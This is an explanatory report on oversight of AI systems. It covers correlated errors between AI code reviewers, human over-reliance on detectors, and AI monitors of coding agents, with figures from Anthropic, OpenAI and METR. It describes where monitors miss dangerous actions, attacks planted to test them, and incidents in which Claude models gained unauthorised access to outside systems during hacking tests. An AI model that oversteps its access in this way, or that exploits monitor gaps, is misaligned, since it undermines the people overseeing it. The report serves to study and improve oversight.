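Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate two reasons why a pair of checkers might fail together. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful items, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is what unrelated misses would produce, and the second is the extra that comes from shared errors. In experiments with 15 models, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The table applies those correlations to the two code reviewers:

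| First reviewer misses | Second reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 9.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.26 | 14.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.36 | 16.6% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.36 | 12.6% |

Using a second reviewer from a different model family reduces joint misses by about two percentage points, while using one from the same family that misses 20% reduces them by four. Gorbett and colleagues measured an even smaller benefit from switching families when they tested how often two models accepted the same false statement, judging acceptance from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, pairs from different families both accepted the statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family. Individual pairs ranged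 from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more from testing its own pair than from checking who made the models.

Some evidence from AI review is more encouraging. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original. Song also could not verify some of the records of the same-model reviews.

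Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 1,000 bugs. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of them. Three combined reviews by Sol found 60.8%, and combined reviews by three different models found 59.8%, each at more than three times the cost of the single review. When asked for a more comprehensive review, Sol found 62.7% for about the same price as one ordinary review. The different models may have lost some of their advantage when another agent merged their findings, because that agent could discard a correct finding that only one model had made.

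These results favour trying a better reviewer or better instructions before adding a second model. A second model is useful if tests show that it catches bugs the first one misses. A human reviewer may add more variety. In the test by Yang and colleagues, people were better than the AI models at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs and bugs that affect reliability.

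### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers can also help a team estimate how many bugs remain. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch. If half of that catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, explains. Suppose a text has *e* errors, and the two proofreaders have probabilities *p* and *q* of noticing each one. The first finds about *pe* errors and the second about *qe*. If they work independently, both find about *pqe*. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *e*:

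estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose the first code reviewer finds 40 defects, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. Together the reviewers have found 50 different defects, so about 10 should remain.

If the code also contains 40 defects of a kind that neither reviewer can detect, the true total is 100 and 50 remain, not 10. The estimate is still 60, because those 40 defects don't affect any of the three numbers. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

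False alarms cause the opposite mistake. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which notes that software inspectors have long used capture-recapture, compares them to the "ghost" animals that appear when biologists misread a genetic sample. A ghost counts as a new animal but never turns up again, so the estimate is too high. The same three numbers could therefore describe very different programs:

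| Situation | True number of defects | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The first reviewer found every defect, and 10 of the second's findings are false alarms | 40 | 60 |
| All findings are real, and the reviewers' misses are unrelated | 60 | 60 |
| All findings are real, but 40 other defects are invisible to both | 100 | 60 |

Checking the findings by hand would rule out the first situation, but analyzing the two lists cannot distinguish the second from the third.

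Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. If this happens in 6 of 100 pairs, the models share at least six errors. They may share others in which both accept the false statement and reject the true one, but the check misses these because the answers are consistent, as correct answers would be. The check is therefore weakest for models that rarely contradict themselves.

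To find a blind spot that both reviewers share, a team needs defects that were found another way. It can run both reviewers on the changes that introduced 20 bugs users reported in earlier releases. If the estimate of 60 is right, the reviewers together should find about 17 of the 20, since 50 out of 60 is 83%. If they find only 10, they are probably missing about half of all such bugs. Yang and colleagues recommend that companies build tests like this from their own code history. But users mostly report bugs that disrupt their work, and a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it, so a team also needs to include flaws found by security audits.

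## What happens to the people who back up an automated detector

A second AI model often misses the same things as the first, so many organisations rely on a person to notice when their detector fails. But a person who reads only the detector's alerts can't notice what it missed, and working alongside a detector also changes how well people search for problems.

### People miss more when there is little to find

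In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reported a similar experiment with 20 young adults. Each looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit, and pressed one key for "tool" and another for "no tool". They did this 1,400 times in about 80 minutes. Half could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

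| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The experimenters had warned everyone not to answer "no tool" automatically, but misses still rose. The corrections suggest that many misses were slips of the hand by people who saw the tool just as they pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained radiologists' mistakes, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while a baggage screener spends only three to five seconds on a bag.

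Later research suggests that people's judgement changes too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change.

To see how this produces misses, suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each item is. Harmless items average 0 on this scale and harmful ones average 2, each group with a standard deviation of 1.

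| Reviewer reports anything above | Harmful items missed | Harmless items reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |

A reviewer who moves from the first row to the second has raised their threshold for flagging an item, much as a manager might raise the software's. Among 1,000 items of which 10 are harmful, this causes one or two more misses and prevents about 91 false alarms. The change is sensible if the aim is to make few mistakes, but not if a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

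The size of the effect in real workplaces is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and they could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 results that qualified. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, which few reviewers do in practice. But it did not differ reliably between professional searchers and novices.

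People seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items from the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

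This problem also affects random checks of what a monitor let through, which can miss harmful items much as the IRS's random audits miss some unpaid tax. If reviewers recognised only 27% of the harmful items in their sample, an organisation whose monitor had missed 300 such items would estimate that it had missed about 80. A fraud investigator who studies each case would presumably do better than someone glancing at a screen, but would still be looking for something very rare.

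### People check less when the machine is usually right

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same face. Each person judged 192 pairs in four blocks, working alone in one block and seeing an AI system's answer in the other three. The researchers told them the AI was 95% accurate in one of these three blocks and 70% accurate in another, and gave no figure in the remaining one. The system was the same in all three and was right about 93% of the time.

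The AI helped overall. The study's statistical model implies that a typical participant was right on about 92% of typical pairs alone and on 93% to 94% with the AI's answer. The results look different when they are split by whether the AI was right:

| What participants heard about the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | 95% | 73% |
| 70% accurate | 94% | 79% |
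| Nothing | 95% | 80% |

The face pairs that the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, so reliance may not explain the whole gap between the two columns. Comparing the rows gives better evidence. Across participants, every block of faces appeared under every description of the AI, so the lower figure in the top row comes from what people believed about the AI. A vendor that advertises 95% accuracy may therefore make its customers' staff worse at catching the 5% of cases its detector gets wrong.

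In a much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on tasks closer to AI oversight, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan by an AI agent. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, and took the most common answer of three people on each item. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which one the model preferred.

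People's overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. It rose by 7.3 percentage points on the items that Sonnet got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, had a similar effect on the items that Gemini got wrong.

Seeing Sonnet's suggestions increased the number of errors people shared with it. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Without help, people were wrong on 63.3% of those, so both failed on 22% of all items. With help, both failed on about 28%. People were useful because their mistakes differed from the model's, and seeing its suggestions reduced that advantage.

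Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison can't establish that the help caused the change. An earlier test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), gave a milder result. AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. So people didn't get worse when the AI was wrong, but the help did little for them on the questions where they most needed it.

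Relying on an accurate machine is understandable, because its mistakes take longer to find. If an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a checker has to examine ten decisions, on average, to find one. If it makes 10, the checker has to examine 100, and each takes as long as before. Bastani and Cachon, cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

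A system can improve overall even when its checker becomes less careful. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes and its checker catches 60, so 40 get through. A better version makes 20 mistakes and the checker, who now expects few, catches four, so 16 get through. The danger is that a manager who assumes the checker still catches 60% will expect only eight to get through.

Checkers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they are doing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies of AI agents in which a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular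 change.

### Whether people lose the skill

A reviewer who relies on a detector may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI systems can analyze the video and mark possible growths on the screen.

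In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

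The researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so something other than AI may explain the fall. The patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may vary with the season or have already been declining. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

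| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 past examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but showed no clear lasting benefit.

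The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors work alone again. If so, it would be less of a concern for a hospital that gives up its AI than for one whose system breaks down for an afternoon.

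The Norwegian result also does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they may have been improving with practice anyway, which would hide a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for over-reliance.

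### Planted tests at airports

Managers can test how well people are searching by planting things for them to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, a system described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The system occasionally takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from its library and adds it to the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was a test. Many countries require airports to use such a system.

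The share of planted threats that a screener reports estimates that screener's recall. Real threats are too rare for real bags to provide this estimate. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). However, one month of results may give only an imprecise estimate for one person. If a screener catches 40 of 50 planted threats, the 95% confidence interval for their recall runs from about 67% to 89%.

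Planted threats may also keep people attentive, because they make threats less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect and only one helped. That remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

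Becker and colleagues tested a version closer to airport practice, in which students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 images that all contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25%. In that condition, students caught more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no rise in false alarms.

In the next experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, which may explain this result. An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore make its screeners better at finding guns but not an unfamiliar kind of bomb. Becker and colleagues note that planting one kind of threat might help screeners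 find others in the same broad category, such as weapons, more than planting one letter helps people find another, but nobody has yet shown this.

Becker and colleagues cite research from real airports in which detection was higher where the system had been adopted, and screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data are secret, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a breast-screening task did not lead people to detect more cancers than having two people examine each image.

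### When planted tests mislead

Screeners can sometimes recognise a planted threat as a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected images sometimes contain visual flaws or show an implausible scene. Suppose a quarter of the test images are obviously artificial and screeners catch all of them, but they catch only 60% of the rest. The measured detection rate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%, though screeners would catch only 60% of real threats. AI models can also recognise tests, with similar results.

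Tests can also be too easy, because the people who write them think of the obvious cases.

Tests can overstate how much a reviewer adds to an automated detector. Suppose testers plant 100 harmful items and the detector flags 90 of them. A reviewer who always agrees with the detector will score 90% while adding nothing. Only the ten items the detector missed can measure the reviewer's value as a back-up, so testers need to plant many more items that the detector misses.

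The same method works for people who check AI-written text. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review the messages. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). A clinic that requires a doctor to review every message might have assumed a much higher figure.

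### When a human back-up works

People often find more with AI than without it. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it. The gain was clear among experienced doctors but not among the others. The Norwegian study found the opposite pattern with the same brand of AI, possibly because it left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. Critics of these systems say most of the extra growths found with AI are tiny and unlikely to become dangerous.

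Even if the loss of skill in Poland is real, a gain this large would usually outweigh it. As a rough guide, suppose AI raises the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points when it is working, and the loss of skill lowers it by 6 when it isn't. Overall detection would then be worse only if the AI were unavailable for more than two-thirds of examinations.

Colonoscopy is a favourable case, however, because the doctor still sees the whole video, including what the AI didn't mark. A bank investigator could only notice fraud the detector missed if they received some of the unflagged payments as well as the alerts.

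It also helps if people make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people working alone were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. In practice nobody knows this, and the researchers tried many automatic rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer based on how confident each was. On average, these rules did slightly worse than always using the better of the two.

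An organisation can instead treat a disagreement as a reason to investigate further. Sonnet was right and the people were wrong on another 15.5% of items, so together with the 12.7%, more than a quarter of all items would need another look. An organisation that can't investigate every disagreement could investigate a random sample and those where a miss would do the most harm.

Reviewers also need enough time and a way to change their answers. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, letting people reverse their last answer cut misses of the rarest targets from 27% to 10%, with almost no downside. Most review software could offer this option. Reviewers must also be able to overrule the detector. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that rules should require proof of this ability, not just a reviewer's presence.

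The same article recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. This requires keeping enough skilled people, which is difficult for a company that is cutting its reviewers, as Meta has done. The Polish and Norwegian studies don't show how much practice people need, so an organisation would have to test its own staff to find out.

Reviewers can practise and check the detector at the same time. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching* (2026), a consultant's opinion piece, suggests that people outside the live queue regularly review a sample of items the system has cleared, as though it had not judged them. Testers can add some harmful items that the detector is known to pass, so that the reviewers have something to find. The organisation can then use the share of planted items the reviewers catch to correct its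 count of real misses for those they overlook.

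## AI models as monitors of AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, and a large laboratory runs millions of tasks. People can't read all of that, so laboratories have other AI models watch the agents and pass a small selection to human reviewers. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what this monitoring should detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

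### What the monitor reads

A monitor may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). The actions include the commands the agent runs and the files it changes. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, which can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading it still misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known method of oversight. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

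Some monitors check each action before it happens and can block it. Others read the transcript afterwards, which lets them consider the whole task but is too late to prevent harm. Monitors give either a yes or no or a severity level, and the most serious alerts go to people. Automated filters often remove so many alerts first that people read only a tiny share of what the monitors flag, as at Anthropic.

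### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement, in which a model approves most actions:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. They also allow edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review those later.
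2. Every other action goes to the monitor, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published its first results. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the commands.
3. The monitor gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the monitor considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.
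5. If it still decides to block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops and asks the user.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor because a persuasive one might mislead it. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor did worse when it could see both the explanations and the results of the agent's commands.

Anthropic published the error rates but no confidence intervals. The intervals below are approximate and use only the sample sizes:

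| What Anthropic measured | Sample | Quick check only | Both checks | 95% interval, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in employees' real use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, from real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The slower check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose 100,000 of an agent's actions reach the monitor, and 100 of them are dangerous. With the quick check alone, the monitor would allow about 7 dangerous actions and block about 8,500 harmless ones. With both checks, it would allow 17 dangerous actions and block 400 harmless ones. Users would much prefer having both checks, since they notice the interruptions and may not notice ten more dangerous actions.

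The 17% miss rate comes from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. These labels are selective because dangerous actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the sample. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

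An outside test produced a far higher miss rate. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that differed in how much an action could affect, how important the affected system was, and other factors. Claude Opus, with human verification, classified 142 of the agent's 253 actions as going beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of these (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions.

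The rate fell to 70% for actions that reached the monitor. The published percentages work out to 64 unauthorised actions that the monitor missed and another 51 that the fixed rules let through without the monitor examining them. Like TD Bank's domestic ACH payments, those 51 would have got through however good the monitor was. The 81% and Anthropic's 17% come from very different cases, so neither is a reliable estimate for another company's agents.

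### Comparing auto mode with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans from 14 August 2026. Its article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that auto mode is at least as safe as permission requests as people normally use them. By the time of the change, users were approving 97% of these requests.

The main evidence is a planted test with 1,053 paid testers. They knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

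| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it wrongly allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116. So even human checkers shared some of the model's errors, and adding one would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

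The comparison may understate how well people review commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong. They also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A programmer who sees three requests a day, about a system they know well, might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

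Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. However, Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions, and a model graded the harm. If the pipeline and the grader both miss some kind of damage, it won't appear in either figure. The difference between the two rates may also partly reflect people choosing manual approval for riskier work.

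For a harder test, Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the monitor against some of the attacks, and Apollo then retested it with others Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that the monitor hadn't simply learned Apollo's examples. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in real use.

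In another test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios for hijacking an agent through material it reads, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models using auto mode. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rule of three puts the true success rate below about 4%. The limit would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but attempts at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike.

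In ordinary use, Anthropic would learn of some misses when users complain that files have disappeared. Users may not notice other misses, such as an agent sending confidential code to the wrong place, because the program still works and nothing is missing.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to review what coding agents do inside the company. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the system reviews sessions after the agents have acted, and it covered tens of millions of them in its first five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as an agent that schemes coherently. About 1,000 conversations reached a moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those came from tests that staff staged.

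OpenAI's figures don't include a miss rate. The lack of top-level alerts may mean that no serious case occurred or that the monitor missed one. The staged tests could help distinguish these possibilities if OpenAI published how many it ran. Suppose 500 of the moderate alerts came from tests. If staff had staged 600 tests, the monitor would have caught 83% of them, but if they had staged 5,000, it would have caught 10%.

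The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported and some that nobody had, so it adds something to employees' vigilance. But these results don't show how many cases both the monitor and employees missed.

The monitor also didn't receive all the activity it was supposed to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that roughly 10% of the internal Codex activity eligible for monitoring probably went unmonitored between May and July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's staff had already found the cause and fixed it while METR's researcher was there. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed to calculate it.

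### A scan that missed an incident

Anthropic searched about 141,000 old transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking tests of their hacking skills, built by an outside company, that were supposed to run without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July 2026.

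In August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR found a set from runs that also had internet access. The AI agent that had searched for relevant transcripts had missed this set, so the scan never examined it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the set contained a fourth incident, from January. Like TD Bank's gap, this one was found because someone had to go through the same records for a different job.

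Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million past transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to estimate recall precisely. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the wider scan also knew what those four incidents looked like.

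Anthropic has disclosed other gaps in coverage. A lapse in its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reports. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August disclosures, also lists a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

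### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic made the August disclosures in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses, among other things, whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February.

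Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company.

METR published an assessment of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached these conclusions:

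- Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026.
- The main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training worked well.
- The risk report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".
- They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
- Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

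The reason for the low risk matters because limits on what the models can do will not last as Anthropic builds more capable ones, whereas safeguards can stay in place. METR's agreement that the risk is low therefore applies to the models of July 2026 and is only weak evidence about later ones.

METR was unsure how often Anthropic's methods would miss a high risk, which affects how much a "low" result reduces the chance that the risk is high. Suppose that chance is 20% before the assessment, and that the assessment gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it would also give a "low" result 5% of the time when the risk is high, that result reduces the chance of high risk to about 1%. If it would do so 60% of the time, the same result reduces the chance only to about 14%.

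Because Anthropic withheld the examples from the published report, its readers would have thought better of the monitoring than those who, like METR, had read the internal one. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security, but public readers had no way to correct for the omission.

METR describes its review as "relatively lightweight". It based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report and didn't examine the monitors or sample transcripts itself, so it couldn't have found a fault that Anthropic hadn't noticed or hadn't written down.

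Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing. Anthropic's comments before publication led to small changes in wording and method, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic had agreed to give METR more access before the review appeared. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same internal tools as its risk team, as well as company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

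More access didn't give the public more evidence. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so outsiders know that evidence is missing, but they must largely trust METR's reading of it.

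Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The bank cases support part of each argument. At U.S. Bank, an examiner who had once worked there finally asked the right questions, and working inside Anthropic could give METR's staff the same kind of knowledge. But finding a fault doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. TD Bank's executives knew about the missing payments and acted only after a regulator found out. That regulator could impose penalties and cap the bank's assets, whereas METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade.

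Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator can check a monitor's coverage, much as a bank examiner compares a monitor's records with the ledger, but has no accepted test for whether the covered agents are safe.

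### Checking what the monitor passed

Random checks of unflagged activity work for AI agents as they do for payments. They are easier in that a laboratory can read what its own internal agents did, whereas Cisco's researchers generally couldn't read customers' emails. A transcript also contains much more evidence than a payment.

The number of checks needed is still a problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the 30 million conversations OpenAI's monitor passed deserved a moderate alert. Staff would have to read about 90,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, which would take 7,500 hours at five minutes each. A below-threshold test would take much less work. OpenAI's monitor already grades severity, so staff could regularly read a sample from just under the moderate level. They would still need some random checks to find cases that the monitor rates as completely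 harmless.

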